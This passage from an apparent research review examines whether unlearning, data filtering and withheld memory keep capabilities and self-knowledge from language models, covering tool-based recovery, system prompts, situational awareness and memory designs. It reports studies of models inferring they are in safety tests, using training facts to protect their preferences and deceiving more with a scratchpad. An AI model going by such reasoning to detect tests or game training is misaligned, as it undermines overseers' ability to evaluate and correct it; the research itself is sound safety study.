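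The scaffold alone might have caused some of this recovery, since it changes the prompt and lets the model take several steps. To check, Chen and colleagues ran the same RWKU agents with every tool switched off. The unlearned model scored 45.8, only 1.2 points more than it had without the scaffold. Switching on the tools added another 22.8 points. For looking up facts, at least, nearly all the recovery came from the information the tools returned.

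### What the surviving gap measures

Tools help the original model too. On RWKU, they raised its score from 57.7 to 74.6. The surviving gap takes this into account by dividing the difference with tools by the difference without them. For NPO on RWKU, the calculation is

(74.6 − 68.6) ÷ (57.7 − 44.6) = 6.0 ÷ 13.1 ≈ 0.46

so about 46% of the difference made by unlearning was still there once both models could search. Gradient ascent is a cruder method that trains the model to make larger errors on the forgotten text. Its calculation is

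(74.6 − 61.1) ÷ (57.7 − 45.8) = 13.5 ÷ 11.9 ≈ 1.13

The gap here is 113%, so the two models were slightly further apart with tools than without them. The table gives the same calculation for every case in which Chen and colleagues tested both models with and without tools. Of the two methods not yet described, rejection tuning trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, and DPO trains it to prefer a false answer to the true one.

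| Test | Model and method | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools | Surviving gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 46% |
| RWKU | Qwen-3-4B, rejection tuning | 57.7 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 67.5 | 48% |
| RWKU | Qwen-3-4B, gradient ascent | 57.7 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 113% |
| RWKU | Qwen-3-4B, DPO | 57.7 | 51.1 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 114% |
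| RWKU | Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 42% |
| RWKU | Qwen-3-8B, NPO | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 2% |
| MUSE Books | Qwen-3-4B, NPO | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 48% |
| MUSE Books | Qwen-2.5-7B, NPO | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 26% |

The ratio is unreliable when unlearning has little effect. DPO lowered the score by only 6.6 points, so a two-point error in the difference with tools would change its surviving gap by about 30 percentage points. The 2% for Qwen-3-8B is more reliable because unlearning had lowered that model's score by almost 30 points, and the tools restored nearly all of them.

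On RWKU, the unlearned model with tools beat the original model without them in every case, including the two in which the surviving gap was above 100%. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model with search scored 61.1, which was 13.5 points below the original with search but above the 57.7 that the original scored from memory.

This happens because a small model has memorised only some of the facts, and a search can find the rest. For example, when asked which collection of novellas marked Stephen King's departure from horror, the original 4-billion-parameter model wrongly named his *Dark Tower* series. With a search tool, it found the right answer, *Different Seasons*. Search helps the unlearned model in the same way, and on RWKU the gain from search was larger than the loss from unlearning.

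The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on MUSE Books, where the unlearned model with tools scored 29.8 and the original without them scored 37.9. Chen and colleagues had trained this original on the text of the novels before the experiment, so tools added only 5.4 points to its score. An unlearned model is more likely to outscore the original when search can find much more information than the original retained from training.

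The two measures suit different decisions. A developer who wants to be sure that a product can't answer certain questions needs the score with tools. On RWKU, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. A developer deciding whether the restriction was worthwhile needs the gap that remains when both models have tools, because the realistic alternative is an unrestricted model that can also search. The proposals to delay self-knowledge depend on the released model actually being ignorant, so the score with tools matters more for them.

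Chen and colleagues don't count every retrieved answer as a failure, because the reason for withholding matters too. An agent that quotes a properly licensed copy of a novel may be doing nothing wrong if the publisher objected only to the novel being stored in the weights. But if the developer wanted the answer kept out of the product altogether, retrieving it is a failure wherever the agent found it.

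### Why some gaps close and others don't

Part of the 46% gap for NPO may exist because the unlearned model didn't always search. It used a tool on only 76.6% of the forget-set questions and answered the rest without looking anything up. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to retrieve information before answering, the model used a tool every time and its score rose from 68.6 to 89.9. The original model scored 74.6 with the same tools but without the instruction. It wasn't tested with the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if both models had it. Many ordinary products include a similar instruction. However, telling the unlearned model to reproduce its search results word for word lowered its score to 62.2.

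Unlearning can also increase a model's tool use. Chen and colleagues found that unlearned agents generally searched more often than the original on the forget-set questions. This may explain why the unlearned Qwen-3-8B agent scored 92.9 on plainly worded questions while the original scored 67.9. The original perhaps answered from faulty memory when it should have searched. The knowledgeless models of Cohen and colleagues had a similar advantage. On questions phrased to trick the model into revealing an answer, the original scored 95.7 and the unlearned agent 81.9. The overall gap of 2% therefore averages the unlearned agent's large lead on the plainly worded questions and its smaller deficit on the more numerous trick questions.

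Gradient ascent shows the opposite pattern. On plain questions, tools raised the original model's score from 55.2 to 79.8 but the unlearned model's only from 38.1 to 39.8. The different phrasing of the trick questions was enough for the unlearned model to catch up, with 74.2 against the original's 74.1. One possible explanation is that unlearning made the model worse at using supplied text about the forgotten subject, a kind of damage that Peng and colleagues found. The damage doesn't seem to be general, because the same agent answered questions about neighbouring subjects as well as the original did.

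Sometimes access to tools led a model to give an answer that was still in its weights, even though the tools hadn't found it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question asked where an author called King, who writes horror and suspense, was born. Without tools, the unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it ran a search that turned up nothing useful about the author, said so, and then correctly gave Stephen King's birthplace from what it called general knowledge.

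A filtered model would have no such memory, so these experiments may overstate how much the same tools would restore after filtering. They may also understate it, because filtering doesn't impair a model's reading the way some unlearning methods do. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a filtered model can read about the missing subject almost as well as other models can. None of these experiments tested a filtered model that could use a search tool itself.

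### When search doesn't find the answer

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on two models, with and without web search. In all six combinations, search lowered the score on the material the models were supposed to forget. But search also lowered scores on the material they were supposed to remember, in one case to 5.3 out of 100. It is therefore more likely that the agents used search badly than that the unlearning withstood it.

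An agent has to decide to search, write a sensible query, choose a page and take the right fact from it, and it can fail at any step. *Deep Ignorance* tested only the last step. Chen and colleagues tested every step, but made the search easier by including a local database with documents on exactly the people or books in the test. On the open web, a weak agent may recover much less. Developers can't rely on agents being bad at search for long, because companies are working to improve it for commercial reasons.

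If the missing information isn't on any page the model can reach, the model has to work it out. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested this by making models unlearn well-known computer science algorithms and then giving them problems that called for those algorithms. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models ever succeeded without a hint, and more complex algorithms were harder to recover. The models kept much of their general ability in programming and mathematics, so they had lost something fairly specific that this ability couldn't replace.

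Unlearned versions of a 4-billion-parameter model did better when given explicit hints about the method. They succeeded in 37.5% of attempts with an algorithm that reverses a step used in text compression, and in 18.8% with one that finds a route crossing every link in a network exactly once. The original model, given the same hints, succeeded in only 0.8% and 0.0%. Unlearning shouldn't make a model better at these tasks, so the extra training may have changed more than its knowledge of the algorithm. But the unlearned models could clearly use guidance that they couldn't have produced themselves.

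Together with the results on famous people, this suggests that withholding works best for knowledge that is hard to derive and hard to find. Existing experiments provide little evidence about such knowledge, because their questions come from published papers, popular novels and the lives of celebrities. Laboratory know-how that nobody has written down might stay withheld even from a model with excellent search tools. If someone later recorded it in a company's private files, a retrieval system connected to those files could supply it.

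### Filtering in a large released model

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had limited the hacking ability of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

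The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on that test. Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, so filtering removed about a sixth of the gain (9.5 points). O'Brien (2026), *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, called Moonshot's results on its own benchmarks "pretty weak" and complained that the headlines had missed this. One likely reason for the small drop is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

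The drop is also difficult to compare with the results above, because it is unclear from the two scores whether the model could search the web or run programs during the test. If it couldn't, the 9.5-point drop was measured without tools, and a product with search might close some of it. If it could, the 81% already includes whatever the tools restored. Finding out whether a gap remains with tools would require testing the filtered and unfiltered versions both with and without them. AsiaOne reported that when Moonshot announced the model, it planned to publish the weights later. Once the weights are public, outside researchers can test the filtered version with any tools, but they would still need Moonshot's unfiltered version for the comparison.

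O'Brien has also changed his mind about how much retrieval matters. In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, he and his colleagues had argued that a model with a search tool would offer an attacker only limited help, because the attacker could search directly. In the autumn of 2026, he wrote that this reasoning was based too much on the chatbots of mid-2025. He already knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from agents that run his experiments day and night. A person with the right documents may still lack the time or skill to act on them, and a capable agent can supply both. He now considers filtering insufficient by itself for models with public weights, and worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. Another participant in the discussion, who had seen little from open-model developers about filtering, asked which companies he meant.

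The footnote's argument was even weaker for the capabilities that researchers want to delay for the sake of alignment. A user's ability to find information without the model matters when the worry is misuse, but not when the worry is self-knowledge, because the aim then is to keep the model itself from knowing how a developer trains and tests its models.

None of these experiments withheld self-knowledge, lasting memory or planning, so any conclusions about those capabilities are inferences. Published facts about a model, such as who made it, how its developer trains models and which tests researchers use, resemble the facts about famous people in RWKU, so a search tool would probably restore them about as easily. Search would help less with memory, because no web page records what happened in a model's private sessions. It would probably also help less with planning, which is mainly a skill.

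## Can a model learn what it is from its prompt and surroundings?

A model can learn basic facts about itself from its prompt, because commercial products routinely include the model's name, its maker, the date and a list of its tools there. It is less clear what the model can do with these facts. A model that has never read how developers train and test AI systems may be able to repeat that it is an AI system without working out what that implies.

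Nobody seems to have measured a remaining gap in self-knowledge, so the evidence is less direct than the evidence on biology or famous people. It comes mainly from prompts that companies publish and experiments on fairly small models.

### General and self-locating information

Carlsmith divides the information involved in situational awareness into two kinds. General information describes the world, including how machine learning works and what AI companies do. Self-locating information covers a particular model's place in that world, namely which model it is, which company is training it, what that training rewards and what the date is.

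Data filtering mostly removes general information about AI rather than facts about the particular model being trained. The blocklist of Tice and colleagues contained 151 general terms such as "transformer" and the names of 9 AI companies, 29 safety organisations and 32 fictional AIs. Millidge's proposal to drop research papers and alignment forums would also mainly remove general information. A filter can remove little else, because developers collect most of the training text before the model exists. Text collected that early won't include the model's release date, for example, although pages about its predecessors may come close.

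A model can learn little about its situation from a sentence in its training data, even one that addresses it directly. In a footnote, Carlsmith told whichever model was predicting the text that it was a language model being trained at OpenAI, on a particular server. He then said that he had made up the details and that the model might be at Google instead. Any model trained on web text could encounter that footnote, so no model can conclude much from it. A similar message in a developer's system prompt is more informative because it reaches one model in one situation and is usually true.

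Developers supply this second sort of information because their products work badly without it. Carlsmith gives the example of an assistant that answers a person's email and books appointments, which has to know the time, whom it is working for and which tasks it can do. He expects developers to provide all this by default, though he thinks some work, such as coding, may not require it. Cotra (2023) made a similar prediction in the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, arguing that a very narrow, text-only prompt can keep this information from a model, but that models are usually more valuable with more information.

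It isn't clear how much self-locating information a model would need before it could scheme. Carlsmith suggests that a model could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the year, it will probably do best by performing well in training and finding out the rest later. If so, general information matters more than self-locating information, and filters are right to target it. But a model can perform well on purpose only if it has some idea of what its training rewards, so knowing which model it is would still help.

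### What one working session reveals

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in its billing software. The agent receives a system prompt, a list of tools and the company's code, and it can search the web. It can learn something different about its situation from each of these.

The system prompt usually begins with the model's name and maker. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page contains the core prompts for its Claude apps. An April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the model's name and family, names two other current Claude models, and lists the products through which people can use Claude, such as a browser agent and a spreadsheet agent. From this alone, a model could learn that it is a commercial product with many users and that its maker releases new versions regularly.

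The same April prompt lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may add to a conversation, in some cases because a classifier has flagged the user's message. Anthropic has a good reason to include the list, because users sometimes write fake messages from Anthropic and the model needs to be suspicious of them. But the model also learns from the list that automated systems check its conversations. Millidge wanted to keep this kind of knowledge out of the training data, and Anthropic supplies it here in a few lines of a prompt.

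The date can help a model infer whether it has been released. The April prompt gives the end of January 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge, and it has a slot that the software fills with the current date. A model that reads this in July can calculate that its training text ended about six months ago and infer that it has probably been released. Developers include the limit because models are bad at recalling it. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply from OpenAI confirmed that the company added such a sentence to the prompts of the older GPT-4o mini. Without it, the model could not identify the limit of its knowledge and made more mistakes about the previous year's events.

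Leaving the date out might not hide it. Cotra imagined a developer in 2025 trying to convince a widely used model that it was still 2023 and that it was still in training. The developer would have to remove every clue to the contrary, including the changes the model itself had made to the world since its release.

A prompt can also contain news about related models. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these prompts closely, quotes a notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to them on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. According to the notice, these events happened after Claude's training data ended, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice". The notice also instructs the model to look for newer information whenever it can search.

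This is close to a natural experiment in withholding knowledge from a model. The training cutoff kept the suspension out of the weights more reliably than any filter could, because nobody had written about it yet. One paragraph then gave Claude that information and added that a government had restricted models made by the same company. Nobody measured how well Claude used the information, but models handle short factual notices better than other kinds of text.

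A model can learn what it is able to do from its list of tools. The billing agent can infer from a file-editing tool that it can change the company's software, and from a chat-search tool that earlier conversations exist. The April prompt also instructs the model to search for additional tools before concluding that it lacks an ability, such as access to the user's calendar or past conversations. This makes sense for an assistant that might otherwise refuse tasks it could do, but it also leads the model to look for facts about its own abilities, which a developer trying to delay self-knowledge would want to avoid.

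The company's code may be just as informative. It could include instructions for coding agents, a history of which changes an AI made, and comments from the engineers who reviewed them. The agent could learn from these how people check its work and which tests it has to pass. Fixing a billing fault doesn't require any of this, so Carlsmith may be right that coding needs little self-knowledge. But the agent will read it anyway if it is in the files, and the developer that withheld the information can't control what its customers keep there.

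Web search can then restore much of the general information that filtering removed. The system prompt gives the model its name, and the model can search for that name to find the developer's reports on how it was trained and tested, news stories, and forum posts by people who have tried to trick it. Cotra described an early case from 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, searched the web for information about itself and recognised a user who had tweeted about it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a model with web access had identified the public test it was taking.

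A developer can't tell from published prompts exactly how much a model receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a more recent introduction to its collection, the company publishes one core version of the prompt for each current model. It uses this version in some chats with web search turned off, and doesn't publish the versions it uses when web search is on. Willison asked a Claude model about a rule that he couldn't find on the published page. The model replied that its prompt also contained separate blocks about memory, past chats, web search and files, depending on which features were active. This is only the model's account, but it fits what Anthropic has disclosed.

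Customers who reach Claude through its programming interface don't get the published prompt, so a company that builds its own product could leave out the name and the date. But a short prompt doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn what it is. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic shortened its coding agent's prompt because its newest models worked better with fewer instructions. Anthropic now tries to steer them more through context, which could reveal just as much.

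### How the chat template changes what a model says about itself

Even the markers that divide a conversation into turns can affect how a model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested this on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model had a base version, which had only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which its developer had also trained as an assistant.

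Maczan prompted the base models with plain text, and the instruct models with both plain text and their usual chat template. He used 40 prompts, 10 of which invited the model to talk about itself, for example by asking what was happening computationally as it produced its answer. Each model answered every prompt 10 times in each condition, for 9,600 answers in total. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim to an inner life, such as "I feel". It also scored, from 0 to 2, how strongly each answer referred to the model that gave it.

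The averages for the prompts about the model itself were:

| Version and format | Disclaimers | Claims to an inner life | Self-reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

With the template, all eight instruct models made more disclaimers and fewer claims to an inner life. The template's markers seem to signal the assistant's turn, and the model answers in the style it learned for that role.

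This is a change in how the models talk, and it is weak evidence of what they know. The questions already implied that the model was a computer program, so it could write a disclaimer without knowing anything else about itself. The models also still identified themselves as AIs after Maczan removed the template. He asked Gemma 2 what it felt like to be itself. With the template, it replied that large language models don't have feelings. Without the template, it wrote about a ceaseless river of data flowing through it and added, "They call me AI."

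A second experiment supports this reading. In three of the models, Maczan measured how average internal activity during disclaimers differed from the average during other answers, then added that difference to the model's activity while it wrote without the template. Disclaimers rose from 33% to 53% in Llama 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2. With the template, the rates had been 52% and 75%. Adding the same fixed quantity at every word can make a familiar kind of sentence more likely without giving the model any facts about its situation. The result is less clear for Qwen, because a random change of the same size also had a large effect on its disclaimers.

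In the table, post-training raised disclaimers by 24 percentage points even without the template, and the template added another 17. Some templates also insert a default system message that names the model, so part of the 17 points could come from that message rather than from the markers. Either way, a developer who filters only the pretraining text will probably still get a model that calls itself an AI, because post-training teaches it to.

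A developer can't check for self-knowledge by counting how often a model says it is an AI, because a model may recite the disclaimer without understanding it, or know what it is and not mention it. A more informative test would be whether the model can use its knowledge of what it is. Cotra gave the example of asking a model to write code that connects to that same model through OpenAI's programming interface. In early 2023, models could write sensible code for this but didn't reliably know how to make it connect to themselves. Carlsmith similarly thinks that if a model's claim to be GPT-4 fits coherently into everything else it does, people should assume it understands the claim. He is wary of dismissing such claims as memorised phrases.

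### Can better reasoning fill in what is missing?

A capable model might need very few clues to work out what it is. *Position: The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that any general improvement in a model's reasoning also improves its ability to reason about itself. The rules of logic are the same for every subject, so a model that learns to draw better conclusions about medicine can also draw better conclusions about its own training. The paper concludes that removing text about AI from the training data won't stop this, because the model can get the facts it reasons from in the conversation.

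One of their examples runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions.
2. The questions in this conversation are becoming more sensitive.
3. This conversation is therefore likely to be a safety test.
4. Developers retrain models that fail safety tests, or don't release them.
5. If the model fails here, its developer may change it.

A weak reasoner might make one of these inferences, and a stronger one could connect them all. Filtering could still prevent this, because only step 2 comes from the conversation. Steps 1 and 4 are general information about how developers test AI. A model that had never read about such tests would have nothing to connect step 2 to, unless something else in the context, such as a web page, supplied the missing steps.

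Step 3 is also weaker than a deduction, though Sahoo and colleagues present it as one. Even if all safety tests involve increasingly sensitive questions, many other conversations do too. A curious teenager or a novelist researching a crime might ask the same things in the same order. At best, the pattern makes a test more likely, and how much more depends on how often ordinary users behave this way. A better reasoner should notice this and be less confident, so better reasoning won't always move a model towards the conclusion that worries Sahoo and colleagues.

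They also offer a formal result:

improvement in reasoning about the outside world > 0 ⟹ SA(s′) ≥ SA(s)

Here s is the model before the improvement, s′ is the model after it, and SA is a model's level of situational awareness. The scale has five levels, from recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour. The theorem applies only if the model already has at least one fact about itself to reason from.

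The ≥ sign means that the result holds even if awareness doesn't change. Sahoo and colleagues add that awareness must rise if the improvement is large enough, but they don't specify how large. If a model reasoned much better without becoming more aware of its situation, they could still reply that the improvement was too small. They also claim that no general method can improve a model's reasoning about other subjects while provably preventing any gain in its reasoning about itself. This doesn't follow from their proof, which shows only that awareness won't fall.

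The proof also treats a model as aware of every conclusion it could derive. The billing agent could work out a lot about its situation from the company's files, but it may never try to while it is looking for an error in an invoice.

In another formula, they suggest that improvements in three kinds of reasoning (deduction, finding patterns and finding explanations) multiply each other's effects, which would make balanced progress especially dangerous. They assume that the effects multiply and don't derive it. The extra effect is also small for modest gains. A 10% improvement in each kind gives a total of 33.1%, compared with 30% if the three were added.

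Sahoo and colleagues report no experiments, so their argument is best treated as a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by taking several models that differ in reasoning ability, removing text about AI from their training data, giving them all the same few clues, and checking which worked out their situation. The closest existing evidence is the experiment on reinventing unlearned algorithms. The models often failed without hints, which suggests that reconstruction from general ability alone is difficult, at least for those models. Carlsmith makes the more modest claim, which is easier to accept, that the more sophisticated a model is, the harder it is to be sure that it can't infer what its developer is trying to hide.

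Models in ordinary products rarely have to infer what they are from a few clues, because the system prompt usually gives the model's name, its maker and the date.

### Is being told the same as having learned?

When an audience member asked Cotra about prompting, she guessed that Sydney had a standard prompt at the start of each conversation. She considered it "a less impressive feat of situational awareness" for a model to repeat what someone had just told it in English. She was more interested in early results in which models seemed to infer things about their situation from their training data.

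Berglund, Evans and colleagues published results of this kind later in 2023, in *Taken out of context*. They trained models on descriptions of how a fictional chatbot behaved, but not on examples of that behaviour. When prompted to play the chatbot, some of the models behaved as described, even though the prompt didn't include the description. This worked only when the training text described the behaviour in many different wordings, and larger models did better. The results showed that models can use a fact about themselves that appeared only in their training text.

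Cotra's distinction is useful for judging how advanced a model is, but it matters less for safety. A model may be able to misuse a fact about its situation whether it inferred the fact or read it in its prompt. Researchers have told some models about their training in a prompt and taught others the same facts through further training. Some models in each group used the information to protect their existing preferences.

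Being told is still different, partly because the model may not believe what it is told. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used some system prompts to tell models that they were talking to real users. When the researchers asked the models whether they were in a test, between 15% and 55% of the answers still indicated that they were. The figures were about the same or higher with an empty system prompt. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised them by a further 13% to 27%.

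The models were right to be doubtful, since they were in an experiment. They seem to have weighed both the system prompt and other evidence, such as the style of the text. This makes it harder to hide a model's situation from it with a false statement, such as telling it that it is human, which the forum commenter suggested teaching a model. The same doubt could weaken the effect of a true statement, but a product's prompt usually fits the rest of the context, so the model has less reason to question it.

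A model may also believe what it reads about itself without knowing what that implies. The best evidence comes from the experiment by Tice and colleagues on AI text in training data. Many of the test questions identified the base model as an AI and also mentioned its developers, training or successor. In one, the model had to design the training process for its next version.

Tice and colleagues also tested the models after post-training with different system prompts. One contained only instructions on how to answer, and another added the sentence "You are an AI assistant." The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 35% of the time without the sentence and 41% with it, while the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time in both cases. On a second set of questions, drawn from a textbook, the unfiltered model's rate went from 29% to 39% and the filtered model's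 from 25% to 26%. The standard errors are between one and two percentage points, so the increases for the unfiltered model are probably real, and the filtered model hardly changed.

The most likely explanation is that the sentence triggers whatever associations with AI assistants a model learned from its training data. The unfiltered model was trained on many stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and the filtered model on very few. Other models in the study mostly fit this pattern. The sentence lowered misaligned choices from 16% to 11% in a model trained on filtered text plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs. It also lowered them from 44% to 30% in Llama 2, an older Meta model that Tice and colleagues included for comparison. One exception was a model that received the documents about well-behaved AIs only at the very end of pretraining, where misaligned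 choices rose from 12% to 15%.

Personality tests gave a similar result. Tice and colleagues told the base models that they were AI systems and asked how they would respond to various requests, including one about whether to destroy someone's business in revenge. The filtered model's answers were closer to random guessing than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. The prompt told it that it was an AI system but didn't supply the associations that usually come with that label.

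Filtering can therefore limit how a model responds to being told that it is an AI, and prompts don't easily undo this benefit. But a filtered model may learn what AIs are like even before release. Tice and colleagues filtered only the stages of training before post-training. Every model in the study then went through the same post-training, which removed most of the differences in personality. It used about 2.15 million example conversations, more than 300,000 of which came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The filtered model had therefore been trained on many examples of how an AI assistant talks before any deployer could write a system prompt. It had seen much less about AIs that scheme, which may be why being told that it was an AI still had so little effect on its choices.

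In a real product, web search could supply those associations too. The tests were single multiple-choice questions, and the models weren't capable of working as agents, so the results provide no evidence about what a filtered model would do after reading twenty articles about deceptive AI during a research task.

The last difference is that a system prompt the model first sees after release comes too late to help it game its training. The prompt could still help a model with bad goals detect that it is in use and behave differently, but there should be fewer such models if training corrected those goals before the model had this information.

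This advantage depends on training ending before the model is used, but Carlsmith generally assumes that developers will continue to train models on samples of their conversations with users. Those conversations include system prompts, dates and search results, so the model would have this information while training was still adjusting its goals. The model can also get this information before release, because developers have good reason to use realistic prompts in post-training to prepare it for the conditions it will meet in the product. To keep the benefit of the delay, the developer would have to remove the model's name, the date and any mention of monitoring from those prompts too, and release a model that had never been trained with those details.

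## Can stored notes and records stand in for memory the model lacks?

Stored notes can stand in for memory of past events and carry an unfinished job or a lesson from a mistake into a later session. They are a poor substitute for practised skill, and the model loses anything the notes omit. In one experiment, access to past conversations raised a model's score on questions about them from 2% to about 50%, with no change to its weights.

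### What a model without memory lacks

A developer can withhold memory by keeping the weights fixed after release, so that the model learns nothing permanent from use. The developer can also start every session with an empty input, or give the model a short input window, so that the start of a long job drops out of the window before the model finishes.

Most products already use models with fixed weights and start each session with no memory of earlier ones. For example, Anthropic's guide *How Claude remembers your project* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session afresh and uses two kinds of file to carry knowledge between sessions. A model therefore has lasting memory only if someone builds it into the product.

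Psychologists distinguish memory of events a person took part in (episodic memory) from memory of facts and of how to do things. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) notes that language models get plenty of facts and skills from training but have little episodic memory. He shares the worry that a record of its own past could help an agent recognise safety tests, and adds that it could help the agent keep a long deception consistent. His evidence on deception is an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. The scratchpad was only a crude form of memory, so the experiment is weak evidence about memory that lasts for months.

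Products supply the missing record through a loop. After a session, or during it, the software or the model writes notes. When a new task arrives, the software selects some of them and puts them into the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the second half of the loop as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

(They are a different team from Zhao and colleagues at Cornell.) Here x is the new task, M(x) is the notes selected from the store M, and the model π_θ, with weights θ, produces the output y. Only M changes from task to task, so the same model can respond differently to the same request a week later.

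### Three designs in current products

ChatGPT carries information over from past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the 2024 version of this memory feature mostly saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. The 2026 version also revises the notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one.

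This design mainly restores facts about the user and earlier conversations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, so the product still failed about one recall question in six. It can help a user resume a project, but a profile of the user doesn't record which steps are finished. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also warns that memory doesn't retain every detail.

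Google sells a searchable store of notes to companies that build agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* describes how a language model extracts the information it rates most meaningful from a conversation and merges it with existing notes about the same user. The agent can later load all of that user's notes or search for those most similar to the current conversation. For example, a customer-service agent could retrieve the details of an old support ticket.

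A similarity search can miss a note that matters but doesn't resemble the request. It also returns separate pieces of text, which the model must put together. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that could only retrieve stored text consistently failed tasks that required organised memory. Agents that processed their notes did well, including one built on Mem0, which extracts facts before storing them, much as Google's system does.

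In the third design, the agent keeps its own files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents commands that let Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory folder. When a company switches the tool on, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude to check the folder before doing anything else. It also tells Claude to record its progress because its input might be reset at any moment, which gives the model some information about its own situation.

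This design restores unfinished plans more directly than the other two. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features, and that every later session read both at the start and update the log at the end. Claude Code also saves corrections from the user, so it can avoid repeating a mistake. But it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes, whichever comes first. The detailed notes are in separate files, which have no effect unless the model opens them.

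None of these designs gives the model practice. If a note records that a test failed because a database wasn't running, the model can use that fact immediately. A note on how to program would help the 1930 model much less, as its attempts to write Python from examples showed.

### A project summarised to 1%

Suppose the billing agent from the previous section has worked on the company's software for three months. Its conversations, code changes and test results come to 2 million tokens, too many to reload for every task. The agent software condenses them into a summary of 20,000 tokens, 1% of the original length. The agent can read this summary at the start of each session and still have room in its context window for the task.

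In the second week, an engineer mentions that one customer's invoices must round down. Nothing depends on this at the time, so the summary leaves it out. In the twelfth week, the agent rewrites the rounding code and gets that customer's invoices wrong. It has no reason to search for the engineer's remark, because nothing in the summary suggests there was one.

Losing even a few details in a summary matters more when a step depends on several of them. If a summary keeps 90% of the details that later turn out to matter, and loses the rest at random, a step that needs five of them will have all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a step that needs ten will have all ten about 35% of the time. A searchable store of the full record helps, but only if the agent searches for the right thing.

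### The same model with memory on and off

Companies report very large benefits from memory. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but the announcement doesn't describe a controlled comparison. Two published experiments do compare the same models with and without external memory.

In *MemDelta*, Wang (2026) tested memory for past events with 500 questions, one of which asked for the name of a playlist the user had created. Each question came with a history of about 50 chat sessions, or 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini answered 2.2% correctly with no history and 3.2% with random passages, so extra text alone made little difference. It answered 47.2% correctly when the software searched the history and supplied the ten most relevant passages, and 49.8% when given the entire history.

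Search therefore provided about 95% of the benefit of the full history:

(47.2 − 2.2) ÷ (49.8 − 2.2) ≈ 0.95

The experiment shows that a model with no memory of a conversation can answer about as well from a few retrieved passages as from the full transcript. This isn't a surviving gap, because no model in the experiment had learned the conversations in training.

Wang raised the score from 47.2% to 53.4% by replacing only the search component, which matches questions to passages, with a better one. For a question about the length of the user's commute, the original component found a passage that mentioned an hour each way in another context, while the replacement found the correct figure of 45 minutes.

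In another condition, the model kept its own notes, limited to 4,096 tokens. That was enough to hold 3.6% of the history, compared with 1% in the billing example. The model scored 42% overall, but only 3.3% on questions that drew on several sessions. Wang ran this condition on only the first 100 questions, and the benchmark groups its questions by type, so the 42% isn't strictly comparable with the other scores.

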